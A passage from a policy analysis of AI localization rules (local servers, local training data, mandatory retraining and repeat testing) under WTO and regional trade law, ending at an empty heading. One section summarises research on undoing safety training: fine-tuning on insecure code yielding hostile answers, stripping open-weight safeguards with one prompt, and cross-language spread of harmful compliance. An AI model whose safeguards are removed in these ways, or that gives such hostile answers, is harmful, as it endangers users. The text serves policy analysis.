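China raised a specific trade concern about the proposed AI Act in the TBT Committee. According to Lachmann, China initially made eight points, including a request to narrow the definition of an AI system. The EU answered that its definition overlapped with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). China later dropped the request, although the final definition remained broad.

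Lachmann concludes that the EU explained its law to others but did not take advice from them. That is a fair criticism of the procedure, because the TBT Agreement requires governments to take comments on a draft into account. But the complaint about the definition doesn't show discrimination, because a broad definition covers European software as well as Chinese software. It may cost European developers more, since they are more likely to sell most of their products in Europe.

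The Act's bans are a more serious legal problem, because a ban can close a market completely. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, found that the Act's list of prohibited systems could conflict with the TBT Agreement and the EU's commitments on services. Soprana also argues that trade law can help shape future AI rules, so the two need not conflict.

Such a conflict might arise over the Act's ban on systems that infer workers' emotions. For example, an American company might offer software over the internet that analyzes employees' faces and reports who seems bored. If the EU has promised market access for that service, the American government could argue that the ban amounts to a quota of zero, as in the online betting case. The EU would probably rely on the exceptions for public morals and privacy.

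The EU's defence would look stronger than the American one did in that case, because the European ban applies to every supplier, domestic or foreign. The Act exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons, wherever they come from. A complainant would need to show that European companies mainly sold exempt systems, or that those systems did the same harm as the banned ones.

A potential conflict therefore does not establish a breach. The greatest uncertainty is whether a panel would treat the software as a product under the TBT Agreement or as a service. If it were a product, the complaining government would first have to present evidence that a milder rule, such as requiring workers' consent, would protect them equally well. The EU could answer that workers who depend on their employer for a salary are not free to refuse.

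### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI law, in force since 22 January 2026, also requires representatives, but only from larger foreign suppliers. A company without an address in the country must appoint one if its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $670 million), if its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won, or if it averaged at least a million daily users in Korea. A company that has received certain official orders over a safety incident may also need one.

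These thresholds exempt small foreign developers from a rule that doesn't apply to Korean companies. The representative's main tasks include reporting on safety measures for very large models and asking the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact". Korean developers have to deal with the same ministry directly. The duty to manage safety risks begins at 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk, and applies wherever the developer is based.

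Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, bases its local presence requirements for foreign providers on the risk of the system. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a lawful contact point in Vietnam. If the system is on the government's list of systems that need certification before use, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. For other high-risk systems, the provider may assess the system itself or hire someone else to do it.

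Domestic providers need the same assessments, so the extra burden on foreign providers in Vietnam is again the local contact. Like the EU, Vietnam can justify this requirement by the need to reach a company when something goes wrong. Foreign providers can choose between an office and a representative, which is a lighter requirement than setting up a subsidiary. Both countries also require companies to store certain data domestically, which is a different kind of burden.

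Certification could become the heavier burden in Vietnam. The law requires certification by an assessment body that is registered or recognized under Vietnamese rules. If foreign laboratories can gain recognition, a developer could use one test for several markets. Otherwise, a foreign developer would have to repeat in Vietnam tests it had already passed elsewhere, and a longer government list would mean more products were affected.

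## Do local servers, local training data or retraining make foreign AI safer?

Vietnam's certification tests check how an AI system works, but its rule that companies must store users' data in the country involves no such check. Governments often demand local servers, local training data and retraining together, citing safety. But a server's location affects who can reach the data, while training data and retraining affect what the model does, so each demand needs its own justification.

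### Which risks a local server reduces

Foreign police can't seize a local server without the host country's help, but they may be able to order the company that runs it to send them a copy of the data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. A rule that data must be stored locally therefore gives much less protection if the company running the server has to obey a foreign government.

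Local servers can also keep a service running if an undersea cable breaks or a foreign government orders a data centre to stop serving the country. They help less if the supplier controls the accounts. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court. Microsoft could still have closed the accounts if the servers had been in India.

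Keeping all servers and data in one country creates its own risk. In September 2025 a battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, and all 709 government systems there stopped. Full recovery took 95 days, according to a report by the country's National AI Strategy Committee, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). A working backup at another site, in Korea or abroad, would have protected the public better than having the servers in Korea did.

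Officials can more easily inspect a local server and punish a company that hides its records. This helps them investigate fraud, but it also makes surveillance easier. Vietnam's cybersecurity law requires companies to give users' information to the Ministry of Public Security on request, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025). A Vietnamese dissident may therefore be safer if the server is abroad.

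### South Korea's plan for personal data

South Korea's privacy law makes it hard to train AI on personal data unless developers first pseudonymize the data by replacing names and other identifying details. South Korea's AI Action Plan of February 2026 says this can make AI worse, because developers of driving systems need images of faces and developers of medical AI need accurate patient records. It adds that the current method of linking pseudonymized records often fails to connect one patient's files from several hospitals.

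The plan calls for a change in the law by the end of 2026, so that developers can train on the original data in a secure cloud after an official review. Under an endnote, the privacy regulator and the science ministry are to write rules for doing this in private clouds "with servers in Korea", and the regulator is also to allow other environments if the safeguards are in proportion to the risk. *Why Korea Should Rethink Data Localization to Become an AI Powerhouse*, by ITIF, an American think tank that opposes most data residency rules, takes the server wording to mean that such training may happen only on Korean servers, which is stricter than the Korean text.

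The National Assembly passed the change on 20 August 2026, and it will take effect six months after promulgation. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), a Korean law firm's summary, lists three conditions:

- Pseudonymized or anonymous data would make the AI difficult to develop.
- The developer has safeguards that meet standards in a presidential decree.
- The project serves the public interest, benefits society or protects people's interests, and the risk of unjustified harm is clearly low.

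BKL mentions no rule on where the servers must be, and the regulator may waive existing limits on sending personal data to a contractor abroad. Whether foreign servers will be acceptable in practice depends on the decree, which the government has not yet written, and on the conditions the regulator attaches to each approval.

Min (2026), in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, objects that the law leaves too much to the regulator and asks who will supervise it. That discretion also matters for trade. If officials approved only projects on Korean servers without writing the rule down, a foreign cloud company would find the practice hard to challenge. The regulator must publish the applicant's name and the main points it reviewed, which would at least help the company detect a pattern.

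There is a reasonable case for extra care with this data, because a leak of original hospital records could harm patients for life. Korean officials can also inspect a data centre in Korea without asking another government. But a stolen password can expose records wherever they are stored. A model can also memorize parts of its training data and reveal them to users, even if the records never left Korea. To reduce that risk, the regulator would have to test the finished model for leaks.

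The plan has mixed aims. It gives developing "sovereign" AI models as one reason for opening up personal data, but it also proposes new rules to allow joint research with other countries. A requirement to use Korean servers would bring business to Korean data centres. ITIF argues that the requirement would also shut out small cloud companies that can't afford to build there, leaving developers with fewer suppliers and higher costs.

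### Vietnam and South Africa

Vietnam's rule covers far more data. A law in force since 1 July 2026 requires companies that provide internet services and process users' data in Vietnam to store those data there, and requires the foreign ones to open a branch or representative office, according to Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam’s new Cybersecurity Law to come into effect 1 July 2026*. The details depend on government decrees. Bach (2026) reports that one of these, Decree 327, requires the authorities to block foreign companies that fail to meet either duty.

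An earlier decree used a narrower trigger. Foreign companies had to store data in Vietnam only if someone had used their service to break the cybersecurity law and the company had not cooperated with the authorities. That decree was valid until 30 June 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Vietnam Cybersecurity and Data Protection*. Such a trigger suits enforcement well because it burdens only the companies that cause the problem.

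Vietnam also has security rules that deal with the dangers more directly. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026) requires operators of systems critical to national security to control access, keep logs, back up their data and test whether the backups can be restored. Officials check these measures before the system starts operating. The same measures would improve security on a foreign server too.

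South Africa's May 2024 policy is stricter than Vietnam's law about where data may go, but it covers less data. Under the policy, government data concerning national security and sovereignty "shall be stored only" on infrastructure inside the country (quoted in ITIF's *South Africa’s Localization Regulation*). South African law allows most personal data to be transferred abroad if the recipient protects it about as well as South African law does.

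Requiring a local copy helps officials inspect the data, but doesn't keep a foreign state away from other copies. Allowing only local copies does more to prevent foreign access, but it also rules out a foreign backup. There is a good security argument for applying South Africa's policy to military secrets, but applying the same rule to every user's questions to a chatbot would be much harder to justify.

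### Encryption, audits and contracts

ITIF argues that encryption and access controls can protect data wherever the servers are. This is largely true of stored data. If a hospital encrypts its records and keeps the key, a foreign cloud company that receives a court order can hand over only a scrambled file.

Encryption is harder to rely on with AI, because data normally have to be decrypted before a model can process them. Some chips can isolate the data from the company that runs the server, which reduces the exposure, but the hospital then has to trust the chip's security. Methods for processing data without decrypting them are still too slow for most uses of large models.

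Contracts can give a customer or regulator the right to audit the supplier and require the supplier to resist foreign demands for data where the law allows, but they can't cancel a foreign court's order. A regulator that relies on an audit also needs a way to act if the supplier refuses to cooperate, such as suspending the service.

| Risk | What a local server does | What else could reduce the risk |
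|---|---|---|
| A foreign state seizes the equipment | Prevents it in most circumstances | Encryption with keys that the customer holds |
| A foreign state orders the supplier to hand over data | Little, if the supplier must obey that state | The same encryption, or a supplier outside that state's control |
| The service stops | Helps if foreign connections fail, but not if the supplier withdraws | A second supplier and tested backups in another place |
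| Officials can't inspect records | Gives them equipment to search | Audit rights, and a deadline for producing records |
| The model gives dangerous answers | Nothing | Tests and changes to the system |

Omaar points out that Britain prefers infrastructure on its own soil even when a foreign service is equally secure and capable. If the two services are equally secure, choosing the local one can't make data safer. It might still help keep the service available in a crisis, but Britain would have to show that the local service is less likely to fail.

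### What trade agreements allow

Two regional trade agreements restrict local-server rules more clearly than the WTO treaties do. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) has 12 members, including Japan, Canada, Vietnam and Britain. Its Article 14.13 bars a member government from requiring businesses to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition for doing business there. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has the same ban in Article 19.12.

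The CPTPP and the USMCA differ mainly in their exceptions. The CPTPP allows a server rule for any "legitimate public policy objective", as long as the rule is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection and restricts the location of servers no more than the aim requires. The USMCA article has no such exception of its own, so a government would have to use the agreement's general exceptions, which follow the GATS and cover listed aims such as public order, health and the enforcement of privacy laws.

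Both agreements exempt government purchases and information that a government holds or has others process for it, so a member could adopt South Africa's rule on government data without breaking the ban. Both let a government take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security, even without the war or similar emergency that the GATT requires. A server rule would therefore be hard to challenge if the government claimed a security reason for it.

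Vietnam's rule seems hard to reconcile with Article 14.13 unless the public policy exception covers it. Several CPTPP members promised in 2018 not to bring disputes over Vietnam's cybersecurity law for five years after the agreement took effect there, and that period ended in January 2024. Vietnam could argue that its police need quick access to evidence. A complaining government could reply that Vietnam already requires companies to hand over information on request, and that it could set a deadline and block companies that miss it without dictating where every company keeps its servers. Vietnam's best answer would be evidence that foreign laws had stopped companies from complying.

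South Korea and South Africa belong to neither agreement. South Korea and Vietnam are in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian trade agreement that has a similar ban but lets each government decide whether its own server rule is necessary.

The USMCA has a different rule for financial companies, and a similar approach could work for AI. A government cannot require a financial company to keep its servers in the country as long as regulators have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to the data abroad. If regulators lack that access, the government must, where practicable, give the company a chance to fix the problem before requiring local servers.

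### When local training data help

Representative local data help most when local conditions differ a lot from those in the original data, which is the problem of distribution shift. Suppose a foreign medical program reports that patients with a certain score have a 20% chance of being ill, but the true local figure is 30%. Doctors could instead estimate the figure from local records. If the true local rate is p and the foreign figure is wrong by d, the local estimate becomes the more accurate of the two, on average, once the number of records exceeds

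n = p(1 − p) / d²

Here that is 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² = 21 records. If the true local figure were 21%, doctors would need about 1,700 records to improve on the foreign figure. A developer can usually do better by combining local and foreign data. This calculation covers only one number, and a large model learns many things at once, but the example shows why a fixed quota of local data makes little sense.

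Many Singaporeans speak Singlish, a form of English with words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and other languages, and safety training in standard English can miss its insults. In 2025 Isaac Lim, Shaun Khoo and colleagues further trained SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model built on Meta's Llama 3, on examples of safe and toxic replies in Singlish. The best method cut the model's toxic output in Singlish by 99%, and the model still did well on standard tests. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of harm, so it doesn't show that the same method would stop bad medical advice.

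Local data can also add little. When the driving experiment moved a Boston system to Singapore, the developer hardly needed recordings of local drivers, but a regulator who required them would have made it pay for them anyway.

The model would have learned the same things from the examples of Singlish on a server in Oregon. Strict residency rules can even keep representative data out of training, as China's limits on exporting driving videos did for Tesla.

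Developers can also use local data without collecting them in one place. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model. In 2022 Sarthak Pati and colleagues used this method to train a model to outline brain tumours, with scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. It was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part that surgeons would target. The scans stayed at each site, but the changes that hospitals send back can sometimes reveal details of the records, so the method still needs safeguards.

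### What retraining can fix

Further training can teach a model to handle a language, style of speech or object that was rare in its original training data. In 2019, Facebook researchers tested commercial image-recognition systems on photographs of household objects from many countries, and one system labelled a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food. More photographs of Nepalese soap would probably fix this, as film of kangaroos did for Volvo.

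Retraining is a poor way to teach a chatbot the details of local law. Parliament may change the law a month later, and the retrained model may still confuse local law with another country's. The supplier can instead let the chatbot look up the current statute and show the user the passage it relied on. This doesn't guarantee correct answers, but it makes them easier to check and keep up to date.

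A foreign model seems to have helped patients in Kenya without being retrained. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to warn clinicians about possible mistakes, with instructions suited to Kenyan practice. Penda and OpenAI reported in 2025 that, across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, and the study did not measure how much the local instructions contributed. Still, a rule that required a Kenyan version of the model would have delayed the tool.

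Besides paying for computing, a supplier that retrains a model has to collect good examples, pay local experts to check them and test the new version. It then has to repeat much of this work whenever it releases a new model. If 30 countries each require their own version and the supplier releases four models a year, it has to train and test 120 versions a year. A small country may get the new model late or not at all.

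### How retraining can weaken safeguards

A model's safety training can wear off when someone trains it further, even for a harmless purpose. When Kathleen Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council studied this effect in 2025, they found that small changes in the training procedure made surprisingly large differences to the safety results. So a supplier can't assume that its Thai version is safe because its Vietnamese version is, even if it made both in nearly the same way.

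Faults in local training data can have much wider effects than the developer expects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. The original model gave no such answers, and training on secure code did not have this effect.

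Deliberate attacks need even less data. Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that they had removed the safeguards of 15 open-weight models by training each on a single prompt, a request for a fake news story that could cause panic. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, complied with 13% of the harmful requests in a standard test before the training and 93% afterward, including many on subjects the prompt hadn't mentioned. The researchers rewarded the models for complying, so the figure doesn't predict the effect of careful retraining. But it shows that someone with access to a model's parameters can undo its safety training with very little data.

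Damage can also spread between languages. Samuele Poppi and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on a few harmful examples in one language could make it comply with harmful requests in others. If a government requires retraining in Thai and then tests only in Thai, it could miss a new danger in English that affects Thai users too.

The Singlish experiment shows that retraining can improve safety when the developer aims for that and measures the result. A government that requires retraining should therefore also require new safety tests for each national version, including the tests that the original model already passed. Otherwise the rule could replace the original model with a less safe one.

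### DeepSeek R1 without the censorship

The American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to remove Chinese censorship. When DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, it approached the best American reasoning models at a much lower cost, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. But it avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, and this affected ordinary business questions too. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of a user who asks how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price.

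Perplexity could retrain DeepSeek's R1 without DeepSeek's help because the model's weights were public. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 censored topics, and the company collected about 40,000 prompts on them in several languages. It then trained the model to answer questions on these topics and released the result as R1 1776.

Perplexity's page on the model, *R1 1776*, reports two kinds of test. Human judges and AI models assessed how often the new version gave evasive or sanitized answers to more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages. Perplexity also ran standard tests of mathematics and reasoning, and found that the new version did about as well as the original. The page reports no tests of jailbreaks, help with weapons or the security of the code the model writes.

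CrowdStrike found insecure code in R1's answers, and Perplexity's tests don't show whether retraining fixed that problem. A government that adopted the retrained model, R1 1776, would have evidence that the model discusses Taiwan more freely than R1, but would still need to test it for other hazards.

The old behaviour could also come back. In 2025 Can Rager, David Bau and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776. It resisted censorship at full precision, but after they compressed it to use less memory, it refused to answer some questions, in line with Chinese policy. Companies often compress models to save money, so a regulator should test the version people will use.

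Perplexity's change would make the model illegal to offer to the public in China. Retraining a model for each country can make it suit that country's government without making it safe for citizens.

### Filters, warnings and limits on use

A supplier can often deal with a local hazard without changing the model's parameters.

| Measure | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on questions or answers | Content that is illegal in one country | It can miss local slang and block harmless requests |
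| Warning to users | Minor or occasional errors that users can check | Many people ignore warnings |
| Limit on use | A serious hazard in a known situation | People lose the benefit as well as the risk |
| Retraining | A skill that the model lacks, such as a language | It can change behaviour that has nothing to do with the hazard |

Filters need local knowledge too. Singapore's government built one for Singlish, called LionGuard, and reported in 2024 that it did 14% better than widely used commercial filters at separating safe from unsafe text. A supplier can add such a filter to a foreign model, update it when slang changes and switch it off if it fails. Other suppliers can use the same filter, so the country doesn't have to pay for a new one with each model. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the filter out.

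A warning does little to prevent serious harm. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a note that it may make mistakes won't help a patient who has no way to check. It would be safer to limit the chatbot's use, for example by sending questions about doses to a pharmacist until it passes a local test. A driving system that can't read local roadwork signs could hand over to a human driver at roadworks while its developer trains it to read them.

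### Requiring a result or a method

For most hazards that a test can measure, a government should require a result and let the supplier choose how to achieve it. If a chatbot must refuse 95% of a set of dangerous requests in Swahili and answer 95% of the harmless ones, one supplier may retrain its model and another may add a filter. Both have a reason to find the cheapest method that works, and domestic suppliers must pass the same test. Article 2.8 of the TBT Agreement also favours this approach where appropriate.

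Suppliers can tune a system to pass a test without making it safer in daily use, and a small country may not have the staff to keep writing new tests. Officials can more easily check whether a supplier used local data or has its server in the country. Some harms, such as unfair hiring, are hard to test for, which is one reason to set rules for training data, as Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act does.

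Server rules are similarly hard to assess, because tests of a chatbot don't measure a foreign state's power over its supplier. A regulator has to look at who controls the server, who holds the encryption keys and which governments can give the supplier orders. The server's location is relevant, but a domestic server whose data a foreign company can read from abroad may be less secure than a foreign server that holds only encrypted files.

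A government can make a method easy to use without making it compulsory. Korea's decree could accept a certified private cloud in Korea as sufficient and let other applicants show that their records are as well protected elsewhere. A small company could follow the standard route without hiring lawyers and security experts to argue its case, and a foreign cloud company could still qualify by proving that its servers are just as safe.

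## How can a particular requirement be judged?

Seven questions can help show whether a localization requirement has a safety case. The first is about the hazard, because a test has nothing to measure if officials can't say what might go wrong. The last is about commercial gain, because nearly every safety rule helps somebody's business, whether or not the rule is necessary. Whether the requirement is lawful also depends on what the government has promised and on whether the AI counts as a good or a service.

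1. Which hazard does the rule address? Officials should be able to say who might suffer harm and how. Turkey's health defence of local medicine production failed partly because it couldn't name a medicine that had run short for the reasons it gave. But anyone can write a plausible hazard into a draft law, so this answer counts for little unless the rule's terms fit it.
2. Does the hazard vary with place? Local evidence can add a lot about traffic, language or disease rates, and much less about a model's ability to help build a weapon. The country may still be a poor substitute for the real cause, which was a gene in the case of carbamazepine and partly the scanner in the case of London's mammograms. If the worry is a foreign state's power over the supplier, no test of the model's answers will measure it.
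3. Do domestic systems with the same hazard take the same test? An exemption for them is a strong sign of protection, as menthol was in the American ban on clove cigarettes. Equal wording can hide the same thing if only domestic firms can meet the condition. Unequal wording can also be innocent, since a foreign supplier may need a local representative simply because it has no local address.
4. Would foreign results or a small local study be enough? If so, a full local test is excessive. A foreign pass may cover a different version or language, but a regulator can always think of some difference. One remedy is for officials to say beforehand which result would change their decision. France's AI evaluation institute recommends starting there, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute.
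5. Does the rule require a result or a location? A supplier can meet a requirement for results from anywhere, so a location rule needs a reason of its own, such as access to servers. But suppliers can tune a system to pass a test, and some harms, such as unfair hiring, are hard to test for.
6. Are the criteria public, the data current and refusals open to appeal? The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) requires testing bodies to tell applicants how long a test will take, explain every deficiency in an application and have a procedure for complaints. Overdue data and vague criteria cost the European Union part of its palm oil case. A good procedure on paper may still never help anyone, so it is worth counting how many foreign and domestic applicants pass, and how long they wait.
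7. Who gains commercially? The winners may be domestic developers, local cloud companies or the laboratory that charges for the test. Their gain shows who had a reason to lobby, but a necessary rule can make money for someone too. Complaints from abroad need the same caution. Lachmann found that governments also use WTO complaints about digital rules for political confrontation.

Adding up the answers as a score would be a mistake, because a rule that addresses no hazard has no safety justification, even if it has public criteria and a good appeals procedure.

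### When is a repeat test worth its cost?

Whether another test would add enough is partly a matter of arithmetic. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which it could reduce expected loss if someone used it in the best way. For a safety test, let

- p be the chance that the system has a harmful fault that nobody has found,
- d be the chance that the test finds such a fault,
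- H be the harm that officials can avoid if they know about it, and
- C be the cost of the test and the delay.

Without the test, the expected avoidable harm is p × H. With the test, it falls to p × (1 − d) × H, but the country and the supplier pay C. The test is therefore worth its cost if

p × d × H > C

C includes the harm caused by delay, such as missed cancers that a delayed program would have found. The formula assumes that the test never fails a safe system. If it sometimes does, C should also include the harm from keeping safe systems off the market. H is zero if officials would make the same decision whatever the test result.

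The figures in this table are invented.

| | Two-week trial on local roads | Second test of safeguards against weapons requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful fault not yet found (p) | 20% | 1.1% |
| Chance that the test finds it (d) | 80% | 20% |
| Harm avoided (H) | $50 million | $500 million |
| Value of the test (p × d × H) | $8 million | $1.1 million |
| Cost of testing and delay (C) | $3 million | $5 million |

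The road trial is worth its cost because the supplier ran its earlier tests where traffic keeps to the other side, which left a lot of doubt about safety on local roads. A six-month trial that cost $15 million and found 90% of faults would not be worth its cost, because it would avoid only $9 million of harm. The country would pay $12 million more than for the short trial to avoid another $1 million of harm.

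The second column describes a chatbot that a credible foreign laboratory has already tested. Suppose one such model in ten has a serious gap in its safeguards, and the laboratory finds nine gaps in ten. After a clean report, the chance that a gap remains is

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

A second laboratory with similar methods would probably miss most of the gaps the first one missed, so its chance of success is only 20%. Keeping the model out of one country prevents only part of the harm, because attackers can use it elsewhere.

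Nobody knows these figures precisely, and for a possible catastrophe the answer depends heavily on H, the avoidable harm. If H were $5 billion, the second test would be worth $11 million, more than it costs. A government that relies on such a large figure should use it for domestic models too.

The calculation is a guide to good policy, not a test of protectionism or of WTO law.

### When the regulator distrusts the first tester

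Suppose the regulator sees a 30% chance that the foreign report is worthless, perhaps because the laboratory tested the wrong version or hid a bad result. A clean report is then less reassuring, and the chance that a gap remains is

0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) / [0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) + 0.9] ≈ 3.9%

The second test also becomes more likely to succeed. If the first report was worthless, even the easy faults remain, and the second laboratory has the usual 90% chance of finding them. Averaged over both possibilities, d rises from 20% to about 77%. The value of the second test rises from $1.1 million to about $15 million, three times its cost. With these figures, the test is worthwhile once the regulator believes there is more than about an 8% chance that the first report is worthless.

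That is an argument for a second tester independent of both the first laboratory and the developer. A laboratory in a third country would do as well as a domestic one if it got the model directly and chose its own methods. A domestic laboratory may be less independent, for example if the ministry that funds it also funds a national chatbot. A government has a stronger reason to use its own laboratory if it trusts no other or wants to investigate questions that others won't.

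The Pacific trade agreement CPTPP makes a similar distinction for goods. Its *Chapter 8 Technical Barriers to Trade*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), bars members that require tests from insisting that the laboratory be in their territory or have an office there. They may verify foreign results, but repeating the tests counts as verification only if they do so at random, infrequently or after signs of a fault. According to the British government guide *National Treatment of Conformity Assessment Bodies*, British laboratories can now apply for approval to test goods in Britain against other members' rules.

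Under a large exception, a CPTPP member may reserve product testing for named government bodies, as long as it respects the TBT Agreement. It must then explain, if another member asks, why it needs the information it demands and how it protects trade secrets.

### Three hypothetical rules

A country where traffic keeps left requires every driverless system, domestic or foreign, to complete a two-week supervised trial on public roads. It accepts results from foreign test tracks and simulators, publishes the faults that count as failure, and hears appeals. It repeats the trial only after changes that could affect driving. This rule is clearly justified because it addresses a local hazard with a short trial that every developer must complete. Domestic developers have an advantage because they practise on local roads every day, but officials can reduce it by varying the routes.

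Another government says that foreign chatbots endanger the public. It admits them only if a domestically owned company retrains them on servers in the country, and it tests neither the retrained versions nor domestic chatbots. The rule is clearly not justified, because the government has named no particular danger, the location of the training doesn't change the answers, and retraining can weaken a model's safeguards. A domestic chatbot that gave the same dangerous answers would stay on sale, while the local partner would collect a fee and gain access to a rival's model. If the government is worried about who can read users' conversations, it should regulate access to those conversations.

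In a mixed case, a health ministry requires a long trial for foreign software that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The rule addresses a real hazard, because the best threshold for flagging an X-ray varies between populations. But the ministry exempts domestic software, which may have been trained on X-rays from a single hospital in the capital and perform poorly on rural patients. The trial also delays a tool that works, which leaves some patients undiagnosed.

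| The original rule | The redrafted rule |
|---|---|
| Only foreign software needs approval | All software needs approval |
| A six-month trial at the national hospital | A test on stored local X-rays within 20 working days, with a trial only if the ministry states a doubt that the X-rays can't settle |
| At least 30% of the training images must be local | Minimum sensitivity and specificity for men and women and for each common type of scanner, however the developer trained the software |
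| All patients' images must stay in the country | Limits on who may see the images, with encryption and an audit |
| A new trial for every version | A new test on the stored X-rays after changes that could affect the results |
| No published pass mark, appeal or review | A published pass mark, an independent appeal and a yearly review |

The redrafted performance rule resembles a suggestion in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) that standards for a medical use set minimum sensitivity and specificity for stated ranges of disease prevalence. As with the mammography program, about 140 confirmed cases would be enough to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. The ministry would therefore need that many for each sex, and more if it wanted the same precision for each scanner. It should keep the images secret, and the supplier can send a copy of the software so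 that the images need not leave the ministry's computers.

The redraft also fits the TBT Agreement better. After a product changes, the agreement allows only the retesting officials need to be confident that the product still complies. It also allows reasonable spot checks, so the ministry could test software already in use if hospitals reported problems.

Domestic suppliers would lose their exemption and their six months without competition, and some of their products might fail. If the ministry rejected the redraft but couldn't say which patients would be less safe under the redraft, that would be evidence that the original rule had another purpose.

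### What would it take to recognize foreign AI tests?

The main international efforts to test general-purpose AI have not yet produced a promise to accept test results from other countries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which ran the multilingual tests, has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026.

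That guide, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), covers tests that a computer grades. Testers should always use the same scoring criteria for different models, but they may adapt the prompts to see the best that each model can do. The guide leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. These are some of the most relevant tests for a regulator worried about weapons or loss of control. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it closely and still disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

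On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but the United States and China did not. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. The declaration would make foreign results easier to compare, but it doesn't oblige anyone to rely on them.

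Recognition also depends on the tester's competence. In other industries, an accreditation body checks each laboratory, and the bodies of different countries check each other under arrangements known as IAF and ILAC. A certificate from an accredited laboratory can then be accepted abroad. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that these networks could do the same for AI but must first extend their work to it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, counts membership of these arrangements as a sign that a country can cooperate on AI. This gives membership too much credit, because a body that is good at accrediting toy-testing laboratories may not know how to judge a test of a chatbot's safeguards.

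Common standards are the weakest basis for judging a requirement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on checking AI. Ninety relied on self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some provisions counted in both groups. The jurisdictions agreed much more on which kinds of test to name than on thresholds, and only two of the twenty included tests of whether people can stop or override a system. In Europe, the standards that would give developers a presumption of compliance with the AI Act were already behind schedule in January 2026, according to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

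Governments can accept each other's test results even if they set different pass marks. For example, if a Korean laboratory reports that a program finds 91% of cancers on a certain scanner, Canada can use that figure and apply its own pass mark.

The United Nations' *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024) offers a possible legal form for recognition. Under this voluntary arrangement, government agencies can signal that they accept independent assessments of the AI in a product, within or outside existing recognition agreements. It excludes self-driving vehicles, which have their own UN rules. Those rules illustrate how much upkeep recognition needs, since GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan for at least two rounds of amendments to them, with final drafts due by January 2029.

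### Countries without a testing laboratory

Many poorer countries can't test advanced AI themselves. At its November 2026 meeting, the WTO's TBT Committee discussed developing countries' shortages of money and expertise for setting and applying standards (WTO, *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting*, 2026). If such a country requires a full local test, the rule may amount to a ban, or officials may have to trust the developer's own report.

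A small regulator can protect people better by accepting results from several foreign laboratories and paying only for the local part. A health ministry can supply the local tuberculosis rate, and native speakers can judge a few hundred of a chatbot's answers. Neighbouring countries with a common language could share that work. The NAAIMES guide leaves open whether cheaper versions of its tests are good enough. This is one of the most useful questions the network could answer for these countries.

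The drawback of relying on foreign laboratories is that they decide what to test. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, warns that governments may come to depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies, and argues for building expertise in many places. Until that expertise exists, a country could accept foreign results on condition that the laboratory includes the country's questions in its tests, which would cost far less than having its own laboratory.

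### Rivals and secret tests

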